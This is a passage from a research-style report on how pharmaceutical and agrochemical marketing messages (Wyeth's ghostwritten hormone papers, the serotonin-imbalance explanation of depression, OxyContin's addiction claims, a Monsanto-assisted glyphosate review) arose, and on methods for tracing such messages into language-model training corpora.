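James Beck, a lawyer whose firm defends drug companies, told Levin that the ghostwriting issue is "mostly bogus". Beck argued that leading doctors have hundreds of articles to their names and cannot write each one from scratch, and that help with the writing does not change the data. The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, who are critics of ghostwriting, agree that professional writers can legitimately assist authors, and they caution that not every paper mentioned in the Wyeth archive was ghostwritten.

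Some academics did shape the papers they signed. Sandra Leiblum complained that a DesignWrite document contained factual errors and overemphasized the role of hormones, compared with relationships, in women's sexuality after menopause. She refused to be an author until the firm made her changes. The article published in 2004 still linked the loss of estrogen to lower self-esteem and sexual desire.

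Study 329 was not ghostwritten, according to nine of its authors. They wrote in 2015 that academics had initiated the study and done most of the writing, and Laden testified that she had acted at the direction of authors who were "extremely involved". If this is true, the evidence of commercial origin is weaker for this paper than for Eden's, where the message predated the author's involvement. The dispute has no bearing on whether paroxetine works in adolescents.

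Companies also point to stricter rules. GSK and Pfizer told Levin that they follow the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to contribute substantially and, since 2013, to take responsibility for the whole paper. Bosch and colleagues had objected a year earlier that a company can put its messages into a first draft before it chooses an author, who can then meet the criteria by revising the draft. The 2013 rule does not prevent this. One of the three critics works for a law firm that sues drug companies, and McHenry and a member of the Study 329 team have also done paid work for that firm. Still, the Wyeth documents show the same sequence that Bosch and colleagues describe.

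Funding disclosures can also be incomplete. In 2001 Wyeth paid for a supplement on breast health that went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles, or the key messages Wyeth had approved.

More recent papers often leave out the firm as well. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026) collected 4,784 publications from the websites of such firms and from company lists in court archives. Only 18 percent acknowledged a firm, and about 34 percent listed one among the authors' affiliations, so at least 48 percent did neither. Some of these firms also run trials, so a missing acknowledgment does not always mean a writer went unnamed.

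The defence is therefore strongest against the charge that every assisted paper is false or dishonest. It does little to show that the messages were independent, because a paper with full disclosure can still be marketing.

### Building a seed set

An investigator can turn these records into a seed set, starting with the planning documents because they contain the message in the company's own words, with a date. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps a public archive of internal drug company documents. For each drug, the investigator should collect the publication plans, meeting notes and instructions to writers, and copy every key message with its date and document number.

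The next step is to follow each planned paper through its drafts to publication. Matching passages of text is safer than matching titles or names, because titles and authors can change along the way. DesignWrite, for example, planned an article called "Estrogen use after breast cancer" that appeared as "A Rationale for Estrogen Use in Breast Cancer Survivors", and it moved academics from one manuscript to another.

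The seed set should also include the drafts. In 1999 a Wyeth employee advised that other academics could adapt a ghostwriter's original version and publish it under their own names, since Wyeth owned the draft. Several published papers may therefore be based on the same draft.

The seed set should record how strong the evidence is for each paper. The evidence for Eden's paper consists of a dated message, an instruction to the writer and a matching published sentence. The evidence is weaker for a paper that appears only on a list like Pfizer's, which proves that a firm managed the paper but not what message it was meant to carry. Investigators should select papers based on these records, not on whether they sound promotional. Leaving out the three neutral gabapentin articles, for example, would make the campaign look more uniform than it was.

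Dates also help test whether the company originated the message. Observational studies had suggested that estrogen protects the heart, so independent researchers could have reached that conclusion without Wyeth. A narrower message, such as the argument about progestins, is easier to trace to the company if a search finds no earlier independent papers containing it.

The independent papers used as controls should match the seed set in prominence, as well as subject, year and type. Healy and a colleague compared the managed sertraline papers with other papers on the drug and found that the managed papers appeared in more prominent journals and averaged 20.2 citations, against 7.7 for the others. Writers are more likely to quote a much-cited paper, so its wording has more chances to enter a training corpus. An investigator who doesn't match on citations could mistake the effect of prominence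 for an effect of marketing.

Independence is hard to prove, since a hidden ghostwriter leaves no trace in the published paper. Investigators can partly address this by drawing controls from journals with strict conflict-of-interest rules. Fugh-Berman and Siwek note that *American Family Physician* has for decades rejected manuscripts from authors with financial ties to a company that has an interest in the topic. Even these authors may have cited ghostwritten papers in good faith, so the investigator should check their reference lists and exclude any control that relies on the seed set.

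### Which campaigns leave records

A seed set built this way will not represent drug marketing in general. Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, found 37 peer-reviewed papers based on internal documents from the drug industry. These papers covered only a handful of products, and almost all depended on legal proceedings. Gagnon and Dong attribute the small number of papers to the difficulty of getting documents and argue that the practices are normal across the industry. That is plausible, given how many firms openly sell publication planning, but the documents alone are not enough to prove it. Courts also keep much of the evidence sealed. In 2012 Bosch and colleagues named five more drugs, including rosiglitazone and celecoxib, whose ghostwriting records were not public.

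People mostly sue over drugs they believe harmed them, and governments prosecute companies for illegal promotion. The archives therefore contain many company-funded messages that turned out to be false or dangerous, and few that were true. Records exist for some other products, such as the weedkiller glyphosate, but they too come from lawsuits.

Litigation also adds criticism of the drug to the training data. A model might contradict Wyeth's claims about hormones because it was trained on many rebuttals, but repeat a marketing message for a drug that was never litigated.

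## Choosing a message to trace: drug advertising and the serotonin explanation of depression

Lawsuits made Wyeth's planning notes public, but companies publish many of their messages themselves, as advertisements. An advertisement names its sponsor and contains the exact words the company chose, so its commercial origin is easy to prove. It is harder to show whether a later text or a chatbot got those words from the advertisement or from somewhere else, though this is much easier for some messages than for others.

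### What makes a message traceable

The message's wording should be unusual enough that two writers would rarely use it independently. The campaign should have a documented start date, so that an investigator can check whether the wording was already in use. There should also be a rival account of the same subject, because a model trained on only one explanation will repeat it regardless of who paid for it. Finally, the message should go beyond the evidence. Wyeth's marketing claim that hormone therapy protects bones was true, so a model could have learned it from any good textbook.

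The serotonin explanation of depression has a clear alternative and goes well beyond the evidence. But it is an imperfect test case because its wording is common and scientists proposed the idea long before companies advertised it.

### From hypothesis to advertisement

In 1965 the psychiatrist Joseph Schildkraut linked depression to low levels of norepinephrine, one of the neurotransmitters that carry signals between nerve cells. Two years later the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed a similar role for serotonin. Much of Coppen's evidence came from the antidepressants of the day, which strengthened the action of serotonin in animals (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023, *Fifty years on*). Coppen cautioned that the effects of these drugs might have nothing to do with the causes of most depression, and discussed other possible causes, including the stress hormone cortisol.

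Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which include Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil, became available to American patients from 1988. They slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. In *Serotonin and Depression*, Lacasse and Leo (2005) compared SSRI advertisements with the scientific literature. The advertisements left out Coppen's caution. In a 2004 television advertisement, Pfizer named a chemical imbalance as a possible cause of depression and added that "Zoloft works to correct this imbalance". The Paxil website said the drug "can help restore the balance of serotonin".

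Paxil's official prescribing information stated only that the drug's benefit "is presumed to be linked" to increased serotonin activity, and did not mention a deficiency or imbalance for the drug to correct. The label is a useful control text because the same company wrote about the same drug for two audiences, and the claim about restoring a balance appears only in the advertising.

American rules allow an advertisement to describe an unproven mechanism only if it discloses that the claim is not established and how limited the evidence is. Lacasse and Leo found no SSRI advertisement that did so. According to a news report on BioEd Online, though, many advertisements said only that low serotonin "may" be responsible. In the eight years to 2005, the FDA sent antidepressant makers ten warning letters, none about this claim. When Lacasse complained, an FDA reviewer replied that such statements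 are meant to describe how the drugs work to people who read at or below a sixth-grade level. The Irish regulator was stricter and banned the claim even from Paxil's patient leaflets.

### The evidence and the dispute

*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review, which surveys existing reviews and very large studies instead of individual experiments. It covered 17 publications from six lines of research. Levels of serotonin in blood, and of its breakdown product in spinal fluid, showed no reliable link with depression. A study of up to 115,257 people also found no reliable link with a much-studied variant of the serotonin transporter gene. Researchers can lower serotonin for a few hours with a drink that lacks tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, but this did not lower mood in most healthy volunteers. Moncrieff and colleagues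 concluded that the research did not support the idea that low serotonin causes depression.

The review has weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. Eleven of the 17 publications met fewer than half of the quality criteria, though the largest genetic studies were strong. In Psychiatric News' *Finding a Balance in the Chemical Imbalance Theory* (2023), the psychiatrist Charles Nemeroff objected that serotonin in the blood is a poor guide to serotonin in the brain, because it also comes from the gut and platelets.

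Jauhar and colleagues point to people who have recovered from depression and are no longer in treatment. The tryptophan-free drink lowered their mood considerably, by 1.9 standard deviations across eight samples, or about 1.1 without one outlier. They also cite three meta-analyses that found less tryptophan in the blood of depressed patients, a measure outside the six areas that Moncrieff's team reviewed.

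The two groups interpret the same brain scans in opposite ways. Depressed patients appear to have fewer serotonin transporters in some regions. The transporter removes serotonin from the gap between cells, so Moncrieff and colleagues reason that fewer transporters would leave more serotonin there, the reverse of what the theory predicts. They also suspect that earlier antidepressant use explains some of the difference. Jauhar and colleagues reply that the reduction also appears in patients who have never taken antidepressants, and that it may reflect fewer or less active serotonin cells. The scans measure transporters, not serotonin itself, so they cannot show which interpretation is right.

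But the critics do not defend what the advertisements implied. Jauhar and colleagues conclude that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression, and Nemeroff accepts that it may not contribute at all in most patients. An investigator should therefore trace the strong claim that low serotonin causes depression. A chatbot answer limited to the weaker claim, that serotonin may play a part in some people's depression, may be a correct summary of the literature.

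Some psychiatrists argue that their profession never took the strong claim seriously. James Murrough told Psychiatric News that drug companies coined the term "chemical imbalance" to sell Prozac and similar drugs, and that clinicians have long told patients that depression is far more complex. If Murrough is right, the phrase would be easier to trace because it would have few independent sources. However, the article cites no document showing that drug companies coined the term, and one earlier use would disprove it. There is also evidence that professionals spread the explanation. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey in which 90 percent of social workers used it with patients, and Moncrieff and colleagues note that leading textbooks still gave the serotonin theory qualified support.

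### Which sources people believe

The survey by Schroder and colleagues, in which students most often named classes and the media as their source, also measured belief in the explanation. Of 1,755 students at three American universities who passed an attention check, 73 percent had heard it. They rated a chemical imbalance as a reason for depression from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely), and 40 percent of them chose 3 or 4.

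The researchers then ran a regression on 1,219 students to see which sources were associated with stronger belief, adjusting for symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and family history. The only association was with healthcare providers: students who had heard the explanation from one scored 0.47 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.65). The estimates for classes (0.10) and for the internet and media (0.03) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

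Students who already held the belief may have been more likely to seek treatment, so this doesn't prove that doctors persuaded anyone. The association remained, at 0.36 points, among the students with a diagnosis of depression. That makes this explanation less likely, but people with the same diagnosis still differ in how readily they see a doctor. The question also varied slightly, because students who considered themselves depressed rated the cause of their own depression, while the others rated the cause of depression in general.

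For tracing the message into a model, the more useful finding is that it has spread well beyond its advertisements. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which most students had learned the explanation from consumer advertising. In later work, most had learned it in the classroom. A training corpus is likely to contain many of these second-hand versions, but what a doctor tells a patient is usually not written down. Doctors, the source that best predicts belief in people, may therefore contribute very little to what a model learns.

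### Why the phrase alone proves little

Suppose an investigator finds a web page which says that depressed people lack serotonin. The author may have absorbed this from advertising, directly or through other writers, or may have got it from research that goes back to Coppen. Bayes' rule shows how much the wording w should change the odds that advertising was the source, A:

P(A | w) / P(not A | w) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(w | A) / P(w | not A)].

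The last fraction compares how often the wording occurs in texts influenced by advertising with how often it occurs in other texts. To take invented numbers, if "low serotonin" appears in 60 percent of the influenced texts and 40 percent of the others, finding it in a text multiplies the odds of advertising influence by only 1.5. If "correct the imbalance" appears in 30 percent and 3 percent, finding it multiplies those odds by 10.

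Nobody knows the real percentages, but texts from before the SSRIs give a rough idea of how often a phrase occurred without this advertising. The estimate is imperfect because research also advanced, and later authors would have written more about serotonin even without the advertising. This is less of a problem for narrow claims. The idea that serotonin has something to do with depression comes from 1960s science, whereas the claim that a drug restores a normal balance is closer to what the companies added. But a doctor looking for a simple way to explain a prescription could also have come up with that claim.

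So a matching phrase makes a text a candidate, but the investigator still needs other evidence of a connection, such as a citation, a sponsor or a passage copied from company material.

### From advertisement to prescription

A message is also a better choice for tracing if it matters to patients. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known experiment on how patients' requests affect prescribing, reported in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*. They trained actors to play patients and sent them, unannounced, on 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York State. Some actors described major depression, and others described adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by events, for which doctors do not usually prescribe antidepressants. The researchers randomly assigned the actors to ask for Paxil by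 name, ask for medication in general, or ask for nothing. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant.

| Condition the actor described | Asked for Paxil | Asked for medication | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |

Naming the brand also affected which drug the doctor chose. The Scientist reported that among actors portraying depression, 27 percent of those who asked for Paxil got it, compared with 3 percent of those who made no request. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, Paxil made up two-thirds of the antidepressant prescriptions given to those who asked for it, and none of those who made no request received it, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

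These requests also made doctors more likely to offer the depressed actors minimally acceptable care, which the researchers defined as an antidepressant, a referral or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Doctors offered it to 98 percent of those who made a general request, 90 percent of those who named Paxil and 56 percent of those who asked for nothing. Advertising may therefore help some people get treatment they need while leading others to take unnecessary drugs.

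The experiment is strong evidence about the effect of requests because they were randomly assigned, but it is weaker evidence about advertising because no actor or doctor was assigned to watch an advertisement. *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, a 2022 survey of people at risk of heart disease, found that brief exposure to drug advertisements was associated with more interest in medication and in searching for information, but not with a greater likelihood of talking to a doctor. For antidepressants in particular, Lacasse and Leo cite research that found SSRI advertising enlarged the whole market.

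The experiment also did not vary the serotonin message, so it can't show whether patients ask for a drug because they believe it corrects an imbalance or because they remember the name. Doctors more often considered and recorded a diagnosis when the actor asked for medication, in 50 percent of adjustment disorder visits compared with 18 percent when the actor did not, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Real patients who leave with a diagnosis and a prescription may later write about both online in their own words, so advertising could influence a training corpus in ways that a phrase search would miss.

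### A second message: addiction is rare

Regulators took little action against the serotonin claim. The claim that people rarely become addicted to prescribed opioids is a useful comparison because its history is very different.

The claim that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids goes back to a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those 11,882, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. The letter contained no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years.

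The FDA approved OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1995, and Purdue Pharma began selling it in January 1996. Purdue maintained that the risk of addiction in pain patients was less than 1 percent. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, a review of opioid treatment, the company based this figure on the letter and on a report of no addiction among 10,000 burn patients.

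In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, published in the same journal, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. The median for 11 other letters from the same period was 11. Citations increased considerably after OxyContin came out. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. CBS News reported that one article described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

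Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. The citation counts don't show who is right, because they measure what authors wrote and not what doctors prescribed. Some authors may have learned the claim from Purdue's promotion and added the letter as a convenient reference.

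The letter, like Coppen's paper, was independent research, so an accurate summary of it is not evidence of marketing. A better clue is an author applying its figure to chronic pain without mentioning that the patients were in hospital. Anyone who had read the five-sentence letter would have known that, so the author may well have taken the figure from someone else. That still does not identify Purdue as the source, since academics also copy references from one another.

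Other phrases are easier to trace to the company. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* quotes a sentence from the OxyContin label that began "Delayed absorption, as provided by OxyContin tablets". Few people would write those words without having seen the label or a text based on it. *Pills and the damage done* also lists the slogan "There Can Be Life with Relief" and seminars that urged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia". The slogan would be easy to find in a corpus, but it contains too little of a claim for any chatbot answer to show belief in it.

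The term "pseudoaddiction" means that a patient who seems addicted is really suffering from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found it in 224 articles, none of which had tested the idea empirically. The term is a candidate for tracing, but its presence is as ambiguous as that of "low serotonin" because it dates from 1989, seven years before OxyContin went on sale.

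In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the drug's risk of addiction. Journals, courts and newspapers have since criticised the company's claims about addiction at length. A chatbot may therefore have learned the rebuttals along with the message, as with Wyeth's hormone claims. The serotonin claim has never been criticised on that scale.

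### Turning messages into predictions

Before searching a corpus, an investigator should write down each message as a claim that a text or a model's answer can support or contradict. Each entry should also include phrases to search for and a rival claim, so that the investigator can count a page that quotes "chemical imbalance" only to reject it under the rival claim.

The investigator should also predict when the wording would have spread if marketing was responsible. Dates alone are weak evidence, because a new drug brings news coverage and research as well as advertising. Comparing countries can help separate these influences. Only the United States and New Zealand allow companies to advertise prescription drugs to consumers (Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi, 2023, *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*). British patients could also get SSRIs, so if consumer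 advertising spread the promise of a restored balance, the wording should have become common in American texts before British ones. The difference may be small, because British writers also read American websites and companies promote drugs to doctors in both countries.

Some of the trends are already known, including the rise of "chemical imbalance" in books and of citations of the 1980 letter in journals. The predictions below should therefore be tested on other material, such as patient leaflets, health websites and course notes.

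| Claim | Marker phrases | Rival claim | Dated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low serotonin causes depression | "chemical imbalance", "lack of serotonin", "serotonin deficiency" | Depression has many causes, and research has not established low serotonin as a general one | Texts for patients state the claim as fact much more often after 1988, with no comparable rise after 1967 |
| SSRIs work by correcting a chemical imbalance | "correct this imbalance", "restore the balance of serotonin" | SSRIs affect serotonin, but nobody has established how they relieve depression | The wording is rare before 1988 and, from the late 1990s, spreads faster in American texts than in British ones |
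| Addiction is rare in people who take prescribed opioids for chronic pain | "less than 1 percent" near "addiction", "Porter and Jick", "11,882 patients" | The 1980 figure describes hospital patients and gives no risk for long-term use | Uses of the figure that omit the hospital setting increase after January 1996, and criticism of the letter outnumbers them after June 2017 |
| OxyContin's slow release makes it less open to abuse | "Delayed absorption, as provided by OxyContin tablets", "less prone to abuse" | Crushing the tablet releases the whole dose at once | The label's sentence is absent before 1995 and appears in company material before it appears in independent texts |

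## Finding the message and its copies in a training corpus

An investigator with a seed set and a list of marker phrases should search for the campaign in the finished training corpus rather than in Common Crawl's raw archive, where many captures contain little text to train on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures and found at least 500 characters of extractable text in only 58 percent of them.

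*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives an example of a complete match. The paper studies tools that some site owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which serves crawlers a maze of computer-generated nonsense. The researchers found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, and its timestamp matched a capture in the Common Crawl archive to the second. They expected about one page, since the same crawl held 34 Nepenthes captures and FineWeb's filters let through 3.0 percent of the maze pages. An investigator can check a press release the same way, first in the archive and then in the corpus, to tell whether the crawler never visited the page or the filters removed it.

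### Searching for exact phrases

Exact searches usually rely on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "correct this imbalance" are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. Each step of the search halves the part of the list left to check, so about 40 steps are enough for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes four public corpora this way (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which total about 5 trillion tokens. It can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as "less than 1 percent" together with "addiction".

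These indexes take up several times as much space as the text itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed theirs to 44 percent of the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes, including three complete Common Crawl releases from early 2025. They also give a score for whole passages. They cut a passage into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, S, and calculate the share that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

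η = (number of pieces in S that occur at least once) / |S|.

Xu and colleagues used the score to find test questions that had leaked into training data. They treated a passage as clean if it scored below 20 percent and as contaminated if it scored 80 percent or more. For a press release, a score above 80 percent suggests that the corpus contains nearly all of it. But the pieces may come from different documents, so the investigator still has to open the matching pages.

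Both tools start from words that the investigator supplies. OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and works backwards. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, connected it to the full training data of the OLMo 2 models, 4.6 trillion tokens including the post-training examples. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match.
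2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest tokens, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an average answer of 458 tokens yields 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores them by the words they share with the question and answer.

A human expert rated the relevance of documents retrieved by an early version of the tool on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Because the tool displays only ten documents, it can miss the source of a common phrase. If an answer contains "a chemical imbalance in the brain", thousands of documents may match, and the campaign's own page may be among them without being displayed. Even if the page is displayed, the match does not show that it influenced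 the answer, as the tool's developers point out.

Exact search misses reworded copies, and even a capital letter or a British spelling can cause it to miss a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in computer code broke long passages into short, common fragments, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Replacing a brand name with a drug's generic name throughout an article would probably have a similar effect.

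The answer may also contain few words copied from the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found little verbatim overlap. Of the tokens that matched, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent in its final decision.

### Searching for near-copies and paraphrases

Near-duplicate matching allows for small edits. The usual method cuts two texts into overlapping sequences of words and calculates their Jaccard similarity,

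J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of different sequences that both texts contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, used sequences of 13 words and a threshold of 0.8 to look for overlap with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. It describes the test as deliberately insensitive to paraphrases.

This test can miss light edits. A 500-word press release contains 488 13-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters 13 of them. If an editor changes five words that are far apart, the two versions share 423 of 553 sequences. Their similarity is then 0.76, so the search misses the copy. Shorter sequences tolerate more edits, and using five-word sequences helped the study of Chinese state media find partial copies. Jaccard similarity also falls when a page quotes one paragraph of the release among a lot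 of other text. To find excerpts, the investigator should divide the number of shared sequences by the number in the excerpted paragraph alone.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, extended phrase search to substituted, added and missing words. Their program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. It compares the query with a candidate phrase word by word. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the i-th pair of words, the basic score is

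1 − log_β (1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The least similar pair of words largely determines the score. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 because "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, even though "medal" and "medals" reach 0.85. The program usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 0.3 seconds.

A soft search for "correct this imbalance" might find "fix the imbalance", but it might also find "worsen this imbalance", since opposites often appear in similar contexts. The program follows the word order of the query, so it is unlikely to match "depression comes from low serotonin" with "people who lack serotonin get depressed".

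Finding that second sentence requires text embeddings, which are vectors for whole passages. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used them to look for reworded programming problems in Olmo 3's training data. They embedded all the post-training data and a random 1 percent of the pretraining data. For each problem, they selected some of the closest passages and had a language model judge whether each one was a duplicate in substance. No standard filter based mainly on shared wording would have removed more than 6.5 percent of the confirmed duplicates.

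The judge was necessary because similarity alone does not reliably identify duplicates. Almost no candidates with low similarity were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 percent of those with similarity above 0.8. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of problems from the programming site CodeForces, but 75.9 percent of the problems had a duplicate among the 100 closest passages.

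Marketing claims may be harder to judge than programming problems, because a claim and its rebuttal concern the same subject and will often have similar embeddings. The judge therefore has to decide whether a passage supports the claim as well as whether it mentions the claim. Sampling can also miss a message. If a corpus contains 100 paraphrases of it, a random 1 percent sample has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), so finding nothing in the sample does not show that the message is absent from the corpus.

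### Checking matches by hand

Every search returns some wrong pages, and a hand-checked sample shows roughly how many. The investigator should draw matches at random from each band of similarity and have two people label them independently as supporting the message, criticising it or unrelated to it. If 170 of 200 pages support it, the estimate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 89. The estimated total is

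Σ N_b × (k_b / n_b),

where N_b is the number of matches in band b, n_b the number checked and k_b the number that were genuine. Suppose that 1,000 matches score above 0.8 and 80 percent of them are genuine, while 20,000 score lower and 5 percent are genuine. The corpus then contains about 1,800 genuine matches, more than half of them in the band that looked almost worthless.

If a language model labels the remaining matches, the hand-checked sample also shows how often the model is wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. Their model judge accepted at least 96 percent of the exact and equivalent pairs but missed 30.4 percent of a looser kind of CodeForces match. It accepted at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicate pairs.

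That last figure sounds low, but it matters a great deal when genuine copies are rare. If the judge accepts a share q of the candidates, catches a share s of the genuine ones and wrongly accepts a share f of the others, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

As a hypothetical example, if the judge accepts 800 of 10,000 candidates, with s at 80 percent and f at 5.5 percent, then p is about 3.4 percent, or about 336 genuine copies. The judge found about 268 of them, and the other 532 or so pages it accepted were not copies.

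A sample of matches cannot show how many copies the search missed. An investigator can estimate this using pairs of texts with a known connection, such as the drafts and published papers in the Wyeth archive. The investigator mixes the published versions into a test collection of ordinary pages, searches it with the drafts, and counts how many published versions the search finds.

### Which commercial text reaches a corpus

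Some kinds of commercial text are unlikely to produce a match because they seldom reach a corpus. Graf and colleagues measured this for comments on web pages by splitting the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Each probability applies only to what survived the previous stage. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages sampled from a Common Crawl release of late 2025. The researchers then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with test passages and processed the copies with the tools used for Olmo 3. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the passages. Rule-based filters passed 28.8 percent of the remaining pages, language filters passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together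 the filters let through 5.5 percent, so the overall probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

This probability is for a random crawled page, and most crawled pages have no comments. For a comment that is already on a crawled page, only the last two factors apply, and the chance is about 4 percent. The filters apply to whole pages, so whether a comment is kept probably depends more on the article above it than on its own wording. Other companies' pipelines may give different results.

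Advertisements that load by script leave almost no text in a training corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found that 92.9 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. They also reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, as a browser does. Most slots then filled, but the advertisement usually sat in a separate frame whose text the crawler could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it was written by an advertiser.

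Articles, product pages and press releases probably matter much more, though this is an inference. Extraction tools are designed to keep a page's main text, which is where this material appears, and quality filters tend to favour the fluent prose that professional writers produce. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner places in the page, so their result for script-loaded advertising does not apply to these.

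No published study appears to have measured how much of an open corpus consists of press releases or sponsored articles. The nearest figure comes from *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance. Press releases made up 1.21 percent of its training data (9 billion tokens). Bloomberg built that private corpus around financial documents, so the share in a general web corpus is probably lower.

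An investigator could get a minimum count of marketing pages in an open corpus by searching for standard labels such as "for immediate release" and "sponsored content". This would miss many copies, because sites that copy a release often drop the label. Counting pages that sound promotional would not give an accurate total either, because unpaid enthusiasts also write such pages.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages containing a claim that one company's product was better than another's, and 65.3 percent of the paraphrases kept the claim. Exact search would miss many of these copies, even if the investigator's seed set included the original page.

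### How a review of glyphosate spread

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of its safety in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" when used in ways that were then normal or foreseeable. They thanked Monsanto scientists for their help but listed no Monsanto employee as an author.

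Fifteen years later, Monsanto executive William Heydens was discussing how to produce another paper cheaply. In an email that KQED attributes to him, he suggested involving outside scientists, with "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and said the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the email became public in 2017 during a lawsuit over claims that Roundup causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

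The email is strong evidence because a company insider had no obvious reason to invent it. But it is a recollection, whereas the Wyeth archive contains the instructions to a writer. Other messages support the email. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes report that employees praised one another for work on the manuscript, including writing it. One employee hoped the paper would become "the" reference on the safety of Roundup and glyphosate.

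Monsanto denies ghostwriting the review. The company told AFP that its involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and was properly disclosed in the acknowledgments (*Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study*, 2025). New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of a violation of its policy against ghostwritten papers.

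Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review ranked among the most cited 0.1 percent of papers on glyphosate, and that the great majority of papers citing it did not mention its disputed origin. Retraction Watch gives 614 citations, from the Web of Science database, while a toxicologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* gives 1,311.

Government documents also repeated the claim. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited the review in answer to a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and endorsed the source by describing reviews of this kind as "the most credible and reliable sources of information". AFP lists the International Court of Justice, the US Congress and the European Parliament's research service among other bodies where the review was used as evidence of safety. Health New Zealand cited it in 2024, seven years after the emails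 came out, but to support a statement about low acute toxicity rather than cancer.

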